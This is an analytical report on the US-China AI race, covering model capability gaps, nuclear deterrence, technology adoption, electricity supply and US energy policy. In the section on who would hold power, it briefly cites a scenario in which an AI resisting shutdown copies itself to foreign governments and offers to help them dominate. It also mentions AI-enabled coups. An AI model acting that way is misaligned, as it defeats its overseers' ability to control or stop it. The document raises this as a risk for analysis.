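Most estimates in 2026 put the best Chinese models six to nine months behind the best American ones. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. According to the Korean site Digital Today, this figure reflects the fact that the model came out in April 2026 and performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half months.

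Other reports suggest the gap is small. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6 percent for June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 percent. But differences in test scores don't show how many months apart the models are. When the best models answer nearly every question correctly, months of progress may add only a point or two. The gap looks large again on a harder set of tests. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late November that the leading American model scored 65 on one index and the leading Chinese model 47, which is 28 percent lower.

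The measured American lead also depends on whether the tests are public. Noahpinion's *China is winning the other tech race* quotes The Economist as saying that the lead is about four months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Open models, many of them Chinese, tend to do better on public tests, probably in part because developers can train on the published questions, intentionally or not.

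The gap also depends on the task. Bloomberg Businessweek had seven models build a website for an imaginary coffee shop, and most of the sites worked perfectly. The job cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5 and $11.91 with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026). But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the newest frontier models on hacking tasks. The harder tasks matter more for domination, while ordinary commercial advantage depends largely on routine work, where price may matter more than a lead of a few months.

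All these comparisons use models that companies have released. An American laboratory may have a better one that it keeps to itself.

Some of China's progress depends on American progress. Chinese developers can train their models on the answers of American ones (distillation), adopt methods that American laboratories have already shown to work, and obtain American chips or secrets. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that without such help China would be 13 to 14 months behind. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore want analysts to separate home-grown capability from capability derived from the United States.

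At Aschenbrenner's ordinary rate of algorithmic progress, a lead of six and a half months makes training about 1.9 times as efficient, and a lead of 13 and a half months about 3.7 times. If AI compressed ten years of progress into one, the same leads would equal about five and eleven years of progress at the ordinary rate. Even eleven years is well short of the 20-to-30-year technological lead that he credits for the coalition's victory over Iraq in 1991, although he expects a lead to keep growing in value as the acceleration continues.

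Theft could wipe out the lead in models. *Against racing to AGI* describes five levels of security, of which only the highest protects a company from a determined attack by a powerful state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and reaching four or five would take more than a few months. A thief would still need chips to run the stolen models, and 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. Chips and power plants can't be copied over a network, so physical capacity would probably matter even if every algorithm leaked.

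Most of China's leading AI companies also publish their best models for anyone to download. As long as they do, a capability that only American companies have today may be available in about six months to everybody, including small states and criminals. Chinese companies could stop publishing if they developed a capability worth keeping secret.

Nobody knows how large a lead would have to be to be decisive. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be and getting no clear answer. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that no single step in capability may be decisive. If AI advanced through numbered levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29.

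The paper represents this doubt with payoffs. If neither state races, each gets 3. A state that races alone would get 4 if its lead were sure to be decisive, but the paper lowers this to 3. If both race, each gets 1, and a state that holds back while its rival races gets 0. The paper concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. On these numbers, however, racing still never does worse than holding back, and it does better if the rival races. The case for restraint therefore requires either that racing alone be worth less than 3 or that one state's restraint make the other's more likely, which the paper also argues.

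### Nuclear weapons

Aschenbrenner imagined that superintelligence could find submarines, sabotage missiles and shoot down whatever was left. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, disputes this in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND collection. He argues that an attacker would need either a first strike that destroyed every weapon capable of retaliation or a nearly perfect defence, and that neither is likely.

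A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of warheads at almost the same moment. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as planned, and the attacker could never rehearse the whole operation. If the attacker had to destroy 200 weapons and had an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each, it would destroy them all only 13 percent of the time. With a 99.9 percent chance for each, it would succeed 82 percent of the time, leaving almost a one-in-five chance of retaliation. In practice the chances would not be independent. One hacked command system might disable many weapons together, so Fearon recommends keeping such systems disconnected from outside networks and using codes printed on paper.

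The defender can also make the attacker's job harder. It can add decoys or choose its movements by coin toss, which no intelligence can predict without seeing the result. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put them in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of enemy ships. If a rival had a perfect missile shield, a state could smuggle small nuclear bombs into the rival's cities. Russia has developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

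Fearon gives North Korea as an example of what nuclear weapons can do for a weak state. It has a tiny economy and 7 percent of the population of the United States, yet the United States can neither safely invade it nor force it to give up its bombs. He argues that before nuclear weapons, the stronger side usually won a war between great powers, but that a conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may win. If he is right, a country could not gain control of a nuclear-armed rival even with an economy many times larger.

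His argument is weakest on timing. Decoys and new submarines take years to build, so if a lead became overwhelming within months, the defender would have only the forces it already had. Some of the countermeasures, such as bombs hidden in foreign cities or missiles that nobody can contact after launch, might also preserve deterrence but make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

Rendall and colleagues object that a threat isn't improbable just because it is hard to imagine. Viruses were hard to imagine before modern medicine, and people guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. This is a fair reason to avoid certainty, but it doesn't establish how likely a superintelligence is to find a way to disarm a nuclear power.

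It also doesn't help those who want to race. Fearon anticipates it and replies that if superintelligence could do anything the laws of physics allow, nobody could safely trust even their own government with it, so the sensible response would be to stop all such work everywhere. A commentary by LawAI, a research institute, similarly argues that the winner of the race will not rule the world if advanced AI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, and that AI is a grave danger whoever wins if it undermines deterrence.

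A lead could still decide a smaller war. Fearon points out that drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. A sudden ability to break into an enemy's military networks could help either side even more. But he guesses that AI would on balance favour defenders, because attackers have to cross ground, which exposes them. Such advantages matter enormously to the people of Taiwan, but earlier weapons have given similar ones, and they are far from enough to let a country rule the world.

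### Invention and adoption

Nearly every industry can use a general-purpose technology, such as electricity. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that these technologies favour the country that spreads them most widely through its economy, even if another country invented them or leads in the most advanced industries. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States trained far more ordinary engineers and used machine tools in far more of its factories, and it became the greater industrial power.

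*Against racing to AGI* reports that Ding and Allan Dafoe draw on this history to argue that a country is rather unlikely to turn advances in AI quickly into military dominance. On this view, strength depends mostly on having many important weapons, such as drones, and the robots that could build them are improving slowly. The country with the best AI may not be the best at making things. According to Noahpinion, the United States leads in AI, but China is clearly dominating electric technology.

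Companies' experience so far fits Ding's account. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. The United States can also benefit from adopting Chinese models, just as China benefits from American ones. Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models, and Polsia, a San Francisco start-up, cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by switching most of its work to one.

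However, Ding's cases are all technologies that people had to learn to use. A superintelligence might train the workers, redesign the factory or do the work itself, which could make adoption much faster. Fearon doubts that this would remove the delay. Even with an excellent design, building a drone swarm still requires factories, suppliers and thousands of decisions by people whose interests conflict. The history of adoption is a good guide to AI as it was in 2026, but a weaker guide to superintelligence, especially one that could replace most of the people who slow adoption.

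### Who would hold the power

A country that built superintelligence first would not necessarily control it. The leading American models belong to private companies, and helping a company get electricity does not give the government control of that company's AI. Cunningham and colleagues mention Anthropic alongside the US government as an actor that might suddenly have vastly superior capabilities. Even a government project might end up serving only a few people. Fearon cites research on "AI-enabled coups", in which a head of state, a general or the leader of an AI project creates a workforce of AI systems loyal only to that person.

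The AI itself might also end up with the power. *Against racing to AGI* therefore questions whether an intelligence explosion would help any state, because control is hardest during a rapid jump in capability, as Katzke and Futerman also argued. Rendall and colleagues add that an AI trying to avoid shutdown could send copies of itself to foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world. The leading state would then lose both its exclusive access to the AI and its control over it.

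### How much power each kind of lead would justify

Even an ordinary advantage could justify a lot of power plants. Suppose leading in AI would add 1 percent to American national income, which is roughly $30 trillion a year, for ten years. The lead would be worth $3 trillion. At Aschenbrenner's price of about $1 billion per gigawatt, gas plants for the 50 GW that Anthropic asked for would cost $50 billion. If the plants raised the chance of leading by two percentage points, the expected gain would be $60 billion, before counting any revenue from selling electricity.

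The calculation is only as reliable as the figure of two percentage points, and it leaves out fuel, grid connections and pollution. It gives little support for building far more capacity than AI companies and other customers will pay for, because each additional plant would probably improve the odds by less. It also doesn't justify safety risks that could cost more than 1 percent of national income. If Ding is right, the country should also spread the new supply widely rather than concentrate it at a few training sites, so that factories and offices everywhere can afford to use AI.

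If a lead would bring domination, a government should spend almost whatever it takes to win, but its time is limited. A power plant that opens after the lead has become decisive can't affect who wins. Aschenbrenner thought that about 10 GW would probably be enough to train AGI, and Anthropic expected all the leading American companies together to need 20 to 25 GW for training in 2028. A government that expected a sudden intelligence explosion would therefore gain much more from getting a few sites of that size running as early as possible than from a target of adding 100 GW a year.

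Building hundreds of gigawatts of capacity would make sense if domination came later, through vast numbers of AI workers and robot factories. But that would take years, during which rivals could build their own factories, steal models and strengthen their nuclear forces. The more electricity the leader needs to turn its lead into dominance, the more time rivals have to respond.

States may also have reason to prepare for coming second. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that belief in an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage could drive an all-out race. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient instead, and expect this to deter conflict without holding back American technology. For electricity, that would favour scattered sites, spare transformers and backup supply over the largest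 possible cluster.

### What would settle the matter

Laboratories could answer much of the question about growth with data they already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, how fast their algorithms are improving, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Managers could also estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers or twice the computing power. The clearest sign of a self-sustaining acceleration would be a laboratory whose progress kept speeding up while its staff and computing power stayed the same.

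By November 2026 the United States had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and American laboratories were making distillation harder. These changes are a rough test of how much China depends on rented chips and distillation. If ChinaTalk is right about that dependence, the gap between American and Chinese models should widen from its estimate of six or seven months towards 13 or 14. If the gap stays where it is, the United States probably cannot keep a lead exclusive for long, however much electricity it adds.

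Evidence about nuclear deterrence will be harder to get. Navies can test in exercises whether AI can track their own submarines, but they will keep the results secret. Outsiders may learn more from what nuclear powers build. A rush to add decoys, hide launchers or develop new ways of delivering warheads would show that their planners took the danger of a disarming strike seriously. It would not prove that such a strike would work, which only an attempt could do.

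## Does electricity decide who leads?

Building power plants helps a country lead in AI only if a lack of electricity is holding it back. China generates far more electricity than the United States and adds far more capacity every year, but in 2026 its best models were still some months behind the best American ones. People who think electricity decides the race usually answer that its effect is still to come. Whether they are right depends on how many chips China can get and how quickly American companies can find power for theirs.

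### Two power systems, measured alike

China generated 10,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, roughly a third of the world's total and 2.4 times as much as the United States, according to *China’s electricity advantage in the AI race* (Tian and Wen, 2026). Large American plants generated 4,429 TWh that year and small solar systems another 93 TWh, according to the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency. Counting the small systems lowers the ratio to 2.3. The National Bureau of Statistics of China reports a smaller Chinese total of 9,716 TWh, which covers only the larger producers (*2025年12月份能源生产稳定增长*, 2026).

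China added about ten times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025. It added 543 GW, according to The Star's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows* (2026), while the American grid gained 53 GW, according to the EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). Because China's total is largely solar, a fair comparison has to convert both totals into average output.

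China's 543 GW included 315 GW of solar and 119 GW of wind. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 5 February 2026* (2026) reports that coal and gas capacity grew by 6 percent to just over 1,500 GW, which accounts for most of the remaining 109 GW. The American 53 GW included 27.2 GW of solar and 15 GW of batteries, which store electricity but generate none. The World Resources Institute counts 5.2 GW of gas, which leaves 5.6 GW, nearly all of it wind. China's solar figure includes rooftops and the American one does not, so the 6.3 GW of small solar that the institute lists separately should be added to the American figure. The units are the same, since pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026) specifies that China's figure is in alternating current, the basis that American statistics also use.

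According to EIA figures in the trade magazine North American Clean Energy, American capacity factors for 2025 were 24.4 percent for large solar plants, 34.2 percent for wind, 58.4 percent for gas and 48.7 percent for coal. Small solar systems range from 10 to 25 percent.

Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026) reports that China had 1,840 GW of solar and wind capacity at the end of 2025, and that solar and wind supplied 22 percent of the year's electricity, or about 2,330 TWh. If the additions came evenly through the year, capacity averaged about 1,620 GW. Running constantly, that capacity would have produced 14,200 TWh, so the combined capacity factor for solar and wind was 16.4 percent. For China's other plants, the American coal capacity factor will serve as a stand-in.

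| New in 2025 | Added (GW) | Capacity factor | Average output (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: solar and wind | 434 | 16.4% | 71 |
| China: other, mostly coal | 109 | 48.7% | 53 |
| China: total | 543 | | 124 |
| US: large solar plants | 27.2 | 24.4% | 6.6 |
| US: small solar systems | 6.3 | 17.5% | 1.1 |
| US: wind | 5.6 | 34.2% | 1.9 |
| US: gas | 5.2 | 58.4% | 3.0 |
| US: batteries | 15 | 0 | 0 |
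| US: total | 59.3 | | 12.7 |

The adjustment cuts both totals by more than three quarters and leaves the ratio at almost ten to one. Comparing raw gigawatts, as OpenAI did, is therefore less misleading than it looks, because American developers were also building mostly solar plants and batteries. China's electricity supply as a whole also doesn't depend much more on the weather than America's. Solar and wind supplied 19 percent of American electricity in 2025 when small systems are included, according to OK Energy Today's *Wind/solar generated 17% of US electricity in 2025* (2026), whose headline figure excludes them.

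Ten to one probably still overstates China's lead in the electricity that new plants actually contributed. Xinhua's *China's power consumption hits 10-trln-kWh milestone in 2025* (2026) reports that Chinese consumption rose 5 percent to 10,400 TWh, an increase of about 495 TWh. Growth in wind, solar and biomass output equaled 97.1 percent of that increase, according to *我国新能源新增发电量占全社会新增用电量97.1%* (Ding, Sun and Yang, 2026). So the new coal plants can have added very little to the year's output, although they may be valuable on a windless evening. American solar and wind output grew by about 98 TWh, based on the growth rates in OK Energy Today. On this measure, China's lead in new supply was about five to one.

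China used nearly all of the extra electricity for ordinary growth, so it has no large unused supply for AI chips. China Lianhe Credit Rating's *2026年电力行业分析* (2026) forecasts that supply will be tight in 2026, with shortages in some areas at peak hours. Still, China's increase in a single year was larger than the 438 TWh that Anthropic's figure of 50 GW for American AI amounts to over a year.

### The scarcer input

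A chip without power does nothing, and neither does a power line to an empty building. For a given kind of chip, a country's AI computing is therefore

computing per chip × the smaller of (number of chips) and (power available ÷ power per chip).

A country with 10 million chips that draw 1.5 kilowatts each, and 12 GW to power them, can run only 8 million. One more gigawatt would let it run about 670,000 more, while another million chips would sit unused. A country with 2 million of the same chips and 30 GW to spare needs only 3 GW for them, so a new power plant would not help it run more AI.

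China has been much closer to the second case. In 2025 the United States hosted 75 percent of the computing power in AI supercomputers and China 15 percent, according to an Epoch AI paper described in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. Carnegie Endowment (2026) similarly reports that almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States as of May 2025. China therefore had a fifth of the American computing power despite having 2.4 times as much electricity. 80,000 Hours estimates an even larger American lead in computing, at sixteenfold.

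A country's total electricity supply is a poor predictor of whether it leads in AI because AI uses so little of it. According to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), AI used only a few percent of American electricity in mid-2026, less than air conditioning. If "a few" means 4 percent, that is about 20 GW.

Plentiful power can make up for inefficient chips, but not for having too few of them. If a Chinese chip needs three times as much electricity as an American one for the same computing, China can supply three times the power and lose little except money. How a country divides its chips also matters. In a scenario from AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, China gathers two thirds of its computing, or 10 percent of the world's, into one national project, while the leading American company has 15 to 20 percent of the world's. The United States has five times as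 much computing as China overall, but its biggest project has at most twice as much as China's. The paper forecasts a modest American lead even if the United States enforces its chip export controls badly.

### What power costs next to chips

By contrast, Andy Xie, an economist in Shanghai, argues in *US-China AI war boils down to a contest over electricity* (2026) that electricity will decide who leads. He expects AI models to become interchangeable, like steel or aluminium, so that the cheapest supplier wins, and he calls electricity the main cost of AI services. Chinese solar power had fallen to about two US cents per kilowatt-hour in 2025. Sending it from the western deserts to the eastern cities can double the cost, but China can avoid this by putting its data centres in the west.

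Simple arithmetic contradicts his claim about cost. Aschenbrenner's figures for the 2022 cluster work out to $50,000 and one kilowatt per chip. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly what American factories pay, electricity for one chip costs $700 a year, or $2,800 over four years of use. That is about 5 percent of the total cost of buying and powering the chip. If power cost twice as much, it would be 10 percent. Power at two cents would save a Chinese company about 4 percent of the total. That saving would be useful, but it would not explain why Kimi K3 did Bloomberg Businessweek's website job for a quarter of Fable 5's price.

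Xie's argument would be stronger if chips became cheap. At $5,000 per chip instead of $50,000, electricity at 8 cents would be more than a third of the cost, and a country with cheap power could undercut the others on everything its AI produced.

Because power is a small share of the total cost, AI companies can also afford to pay a lot for it. A modern gas plant costs about $2,000 per kilowatt, according to Martos (2026), who tracks such plants for the research group Global Energy Monitor. This is double Aschenbrenner's price, so 50 GW of gas plants would cost $100 billion rather than $50 billion, but that is still only 4 percent of the cluster's cost. A developer that writes off a 1 GW, $50 billion cluster over four years loses $12.5 billion for every year the chips stand idle, about six times the price of the gas plant needed to power it. The developer should be willing to pay well over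 the usual price to get power a year earlier.

### Where American supply falls short

Spending more does not always get an AI company electricity sooner, especially when the others waiting for it are also rich. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* argued in 2025 that power was holding American AI back, and the government came to agree. Energy Intelligence's *US Grid Constraints Dent Data Center Demand Outlook* reports that the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, complained that the country could not build data centres fast enough "because they can't get enough power". Musk, who builds some of the largest computing clusters, called electricity the key constraint on AI and predicted that China would eventually far exceed everyone else in computing, partly for this reason.

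The problem is largely timing, as Anthropic had warned. A large data centre takes 12 to 24 months to build, while new power plants and lines take three to seven years, according to Xie, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems*. Before a site opens, it must also go through interconnection, which is the study, approval and building work that links a plant or a large user to the grid. Planners typically assume that every site will draw its full power at the same time as everyone else, which leads to larger upgrades and longer waits, as CSIS's *Power Access for AI* explains.

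Equipment is scarce too. According to Tian and Wen, the International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, finds that waiting times for critical grid components have doubled in three years. Transformers, which raise or lower the voltage where a plant or data centre meets the grid, are especially scarce. Wen Yonggang, a data scientist in Singapore, told Tian and Wen that the United States does not make enough of them and imports many, including from China. An American crash programme would therefore depend partly on Chinese factories. Gas turbines are also in short supply. Orders reached 51 GW in 2025, the most since 2000, according to S&P Global's *Data center loads drive gas turbine orders to highest level since 2000* (2026).

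Ostrovsky estimates that AI data centres across the United States as a whole could need 100 GW by 2030 if current trends continue. Starting from 20 GW in mid-2026, they would need roughly 20 GW more constant supply each year. The plants the country added in 2025 will produce 12.7 GW on average, and homes, factories and electric cars will use some of that. Developers plan a record 86 GW for 2026, but more than a quarter of it is batteries. At the capacity factors above, the new solar, wind and gas plants would produce about 18 GW on average if every one opened on time. So the plants added in 2025 were too few for AI to keep growing on new plants alone, and those planned for 2026 are only just about enough.

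That calculation leaves out the country's existing power plants. In 2025, American coal plants ran at less than half of their capacity on average, and gas plants at less than 60 percent.

### Ways around the shortage

Utilities build enough capacity for the hottest afternoons and coldest mornings of the year, so they have some to spare most of the time. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated how much new demand this spare capacity could serve. According to the newsletter Hyperdimensional, they found that the American grid could take on 76 GW of data centres without any new power plants if the data centres cut their use for 0.25 percent of the year, equivalent to shutting down for 22 hours. For the 1 GW cluster above, this would waste about $31 million of chip time a year, far less than the cost of waiting.

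Ostrovsky objects that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy. Training needs thousands of chips running in step, and customers keep using AI in hot weather. Power markets can already induce generators to cut output when there is too much electricity, but CSIS points out that no equivalent arrangement pays large users to cut demand when there is too little. The 76 GW is also a national total, and congested lines will keep some of the spare capacity from reaching data centres. Even so, a company could cover many short peaks with batteries. The United States added more than 40 GW of them in five years, though they usually run down after a few hours.

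The highest solar output on Texas's main grid rose from 4 GW in December 2020 to 29.8 GW in September 2025, according to the magazine Works in Progress. In 2020, power at one in the afternoon was worth 93 percent as much as power in the most expensive hour. By 2025, that had fallen to 39 percent. A data centre that can move more of its work to midday can therefore buy cheaper power and avoid competing for evening supply.

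Other companies generate some or all of their power on site. xAI used gas turbines to open a 140 MW data centre in 122 days, and nitrogen dioxide, which can worsen lung disease, rose sharply in nearby parts of Memphis. OpenAI's 1.2 GW Stargate campus at Abilene, Texas, combines a grid connection with about 360 MW of permitted on-site turbines. In Louisiana, according to Xie and colleagues, Meta instead arranged for the local utility to build three gas units totalling 2.26 GW and up to 1.5 GW of solar. Meta has contracted to cover the costs, much as the AEC did for OVEC's coal plants in 1952.

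In August 2026, Martos counted 52 GW of gas plants under construction in the United States, up 76 percent in six months, and 24 GW in China. The United States had become the world's leading builder of gas power, and about a third of that capacity, 16.9 GW, would supply data centres directly. Counting projects at every stage, 189 GW was meant for data centres. To avoid the turbine queue, developers had more than tripled their planned use of engines, to 45 GW. Engines are much quicker to make and install, but burn more gas per unit of electricity than the best turbine plants. *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%* (Day and Chediak, 2026) estimates the effect on emissions.

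Passing China in gas is a narrow achievement, since China relies on coal, wind and solar. Gabbatiss (2026) reports in *AI boom means US is now ‘investing more’ in fossil-fuel power* that American investment in fossil-fuel power has also overtaken China's, but part of that investment reflects soaring turbine prices, so it buys less than it seems to. Still, 52 GW of gas plants running at the usual capacity factor would generate about 30 GW on average, more than twice what all the plants added in 2025 will supply.

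Most of the remaining planned capacity may never be built. Worldwide, more than three quarters of planned gas capacity is at an early stage, and over half of the projects tied to data centres have no named manufacturer for their turbines or engines. Developers delayed the start of about 45 GW in the first half of 2026. Martos says it is "nearly impossible nowadays to guess" which proposals are real. Rives and Dlin (2026) found that American plans for fossil-fuel plants slowed in the second quarter, amid protests against data centres and rising power costs.

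Completed sites are better evidence than plans. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for the power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, the record grows a little over fivefold in two years, whereas Aschenbrenner assumed tenfold. Power may be one reason for the difference, along with money and chips, but it has not stopped the largest sites from growing quickly.

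Ostrovsky thinks American supply will "probably" keep up, which seems about right. The evidence points to a shortage that delays projects, raises their cost and makes them more polluting, but not yet to one that leaves American companies with less computing power than Chinese ones.

### Short of power in Virginia, not in Texas

American data centres can be very short of power even though the country as a whole has enough. TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* (2026) describes the problem as more local than national, and Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, attributes it to whether the grid can deliver power to the right place at the right time. Britain has had the same problem. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, reports that from 2022 some housing developers in West London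 were told they might have to wait until 2037 for a grid connection, partly because data centres had taken the local capacity.

The density of the new sites makes this worse. Meta's Louisiana campus, planned to reach 5 GW, would use about 1 GW per square mile. Parts of Manhattan use twice that at their peak, but they draw it through many separate lines, while a campus draws all its power through one or a few connection points.

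*Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares forecast data-centre demand in 2030 with each region's generating capacity. Demand is nearly half of capacity in Ireland, more than a quarter in Oregon and less than a tenth in Texas. The forecast covers only six companies, which together would use at most 295 TWh worldwide, or about 34 GW. If Ostrovsky's figure of 100 GW for the United States alone is more accurate, the strain would be much greater, but probably in many of the same places.

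A local power shortage hurts a region more than it hurts a country, because a developer that cannot get power in Virginia can build in Texas, and many are trying to. Texas has 122 GW of gas plants in development, more than any country outside the United States, and 77 GW of that is for data centres. Moving delays a company and may leave it with a worse site. Local shortages would end the United States' lead only if good sites ran out everywhere, or if every state began to have shortages like Virginia's.

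### Training and everyday use

Training the largest models takes a great deal of power in one place, but either the United States or China could supply it, because it is a small share of what each country generates. Brookings' *Interwoven frontiers* suggests that within a few years, training a single leading model might take as much electricity as 5 million American households use in a year. At Ostrovsky's figure of 29 kilowatt-hours a day per household, that is 53 TWh, about 1.2 percent of American generation in 2025 and 0.5 percent of Chinese generation.

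The difficulty is getting enough electricity at one site. Ostrovsky expects training could need 10 GW by the end of the decade, more than the largest American power plant can produce. Companies could get round this by linking several data centres with fibre-optic cable and training one model across all of them. The number of chips and the skill of the engineers who coordinate them would then matter more than any single power plant.

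Everyday use differs from training because a company can answer customers' questions from many smaller sites, wherever power is available, so no single grid has to carry the load. But the total demand has no obvious limit. A country that wants AI in every office and factory, or millions of copies of an AI researcher, may need far more power than it took to train the model. Supplying 100 GW would take a fifth of American generation but only a twelfth of China's. Electricity is therefore unlikely to decide which country trains the best model, but it could well decide which can use one everywhere. If Ding is right that adoption matters more than invention, widespread use is a stronger argument than training for building power plants, and it doesn't depend on superintelligence.

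### When power could become decisive

The argument that electricity decides who leads would be much stronger if China had enough chips. Suppose the United States has five times China's computing power but cannot get any more electricity for AI, while China doubles its chips every year. If chips improve equally fast in both countries, China catches up in a little over two years. If the American lead were sixteenfold, it would take four years. If American power for AI still grew by half each year, closing the fivefold gap would take between five and six years. A power shortage would therefore end the American lead only if it were severe and lasted for years, and if China kept doubling its chips throughout.

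Supplying the power would be the easy part for China. If its chips used three times as much electricity for the same work, matching 20 GW of American AI would take 60 GW, about half the average output of the plants China added in 2025.

Looser American export controls would help China catch up sooner. While advanced chips are in short supply, each one sold to China also leaves one fewer for American data centres. But American companies would lose little if they had no power to run those chips. An electricity shortage in the United States would therefore weaken the case for the export controls that now keep China behind, and give Nvidia a good reason to ask for permission to sell chips to China.

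## The United States: what rivalry has moved and what has held it back

Since January 2025 the Trump administration has tried to shorten American data centres' wait for power with emergency declarations, nuclear orders, a national AI plan and a new permitting law, and it has cited foreign rivals in support of most of them. By December 2026 these measures had changed a great deal of law but added very little electricity, partly because few large plants begun under Trump could have opened by then, and partly because a president controls only some of the American power system.

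### Emergencies and orders

Trump declared a national energy emergency on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order linked a reliable electricity supply to the country's place at the forefront of technology and directed agencies to use emergency procedures for energy projects. The Interior Department then limited environmental reviews, which could take two years, to 28 days. But the order's definition of energy left out wind and solar, which made up more than 60 percent of the capacity that the grid gained that year, so adding power quickly was not the government's only aim. Fifteen states sued in May 2025, arguing that there was no emergency.

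The Energy Department also used an older emergency power to keep ageing plants open. In May 2025, eight days before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, the department ordered it to keep running. The plant can supply about 1.4 GW. Such orders add no new capacity, but they keep existing capacity in service immediately, whereas new plants take time to build.

On 23 May 2025 Trump signed four orders on nuclear power. They set a goal of 400 GW of nuclear capacity by 2050, up from about 100 GW, and told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, to decide on applications within 18 months. They also called for three experimental reactors to be running by 4 July 2026. KIOS's *The Trump Administration exempts new nuclear reactors from environmental review* (2026) reports that about ten start-ups took part, backed by billions of dollars in private money,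 much of it from Silicon Valley. In February 2026 the Energy Department exempted experimental reactors from environmental review, days after NPR revealed that officials had secretly loosened the internal safety and environmental rules for them. Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank, thought the exemption was appropriate for some of the reactors. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that the designs had existed mainly on paper and that any reactor can have a severe accident.

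In July 2026 the NRC proposed limiting its environmental reviews largely to radiation and security. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Sweeping NEPA Overhaul* (2026) traces the proposal to one of Trump's orders, a 2023 law and a 2025 Supreme Court ruling, so part of the change was under way before he returned to office. No commercial reactor begun since the orders could be in service yet. Trump complained in December 2026 that China had opened 11 nuclear plants in four years and the United States only one. The American plant was presumably Vogtle in Georgia, whose two new reactors opened in 2023 and 2024, each about seven years late.

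The measure most openly about rivalry was the AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*. It contrasted America's stagnant power supply with China's growing grid and recommended keeping existing plants open, carrying more power on existing lines, and building geothermal and nuclear plants. Trump signed an order the same day to speed up federal permits for data centres that need more than 100 MW, and the Energy Department offered developers land at four of its sites, including Oak Ridge and Paducah. Anthropic had asked for both that month. But the plan set no target in gigawatts and could not bind the states, which approve most power plants.

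Trump declared a second emergency on 26 August 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Declares a National Emergency* (2026) describes its purpose as protecting the security and integrity of the bulk-power system, meaning the large power plants and high-voltage lines. Trump had issued a similar order in 2020 that let the government bar utilities from installing equipment made by foreign adversaries, but his successor, Joe Biden, suspended it. If officials use the new emergency in the same way to guard against Chinese sabotage, they will worsen the equipment shortage, because some of the scarce transformers come from China. That would slow the construction that competition with China over AI is supposed to speed up.

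### Connecting large loads

In October 2025 the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to write national rules for connecting large loads, which are single users with very high demand, such as data centres. The grid operator PJM set the threshold at 50 MW in 2026. FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales, while the states regulate sales to final customers and most decisions about where to build. A federal rule would have given developers one procedure instead of dozens.

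On 18 June 2026, FERC told six regional grid operators to justify their own rules or change them, rather than write a rule itself. Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators failed to deal with its concerns. He called this "a statement of duty" and not a threat (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

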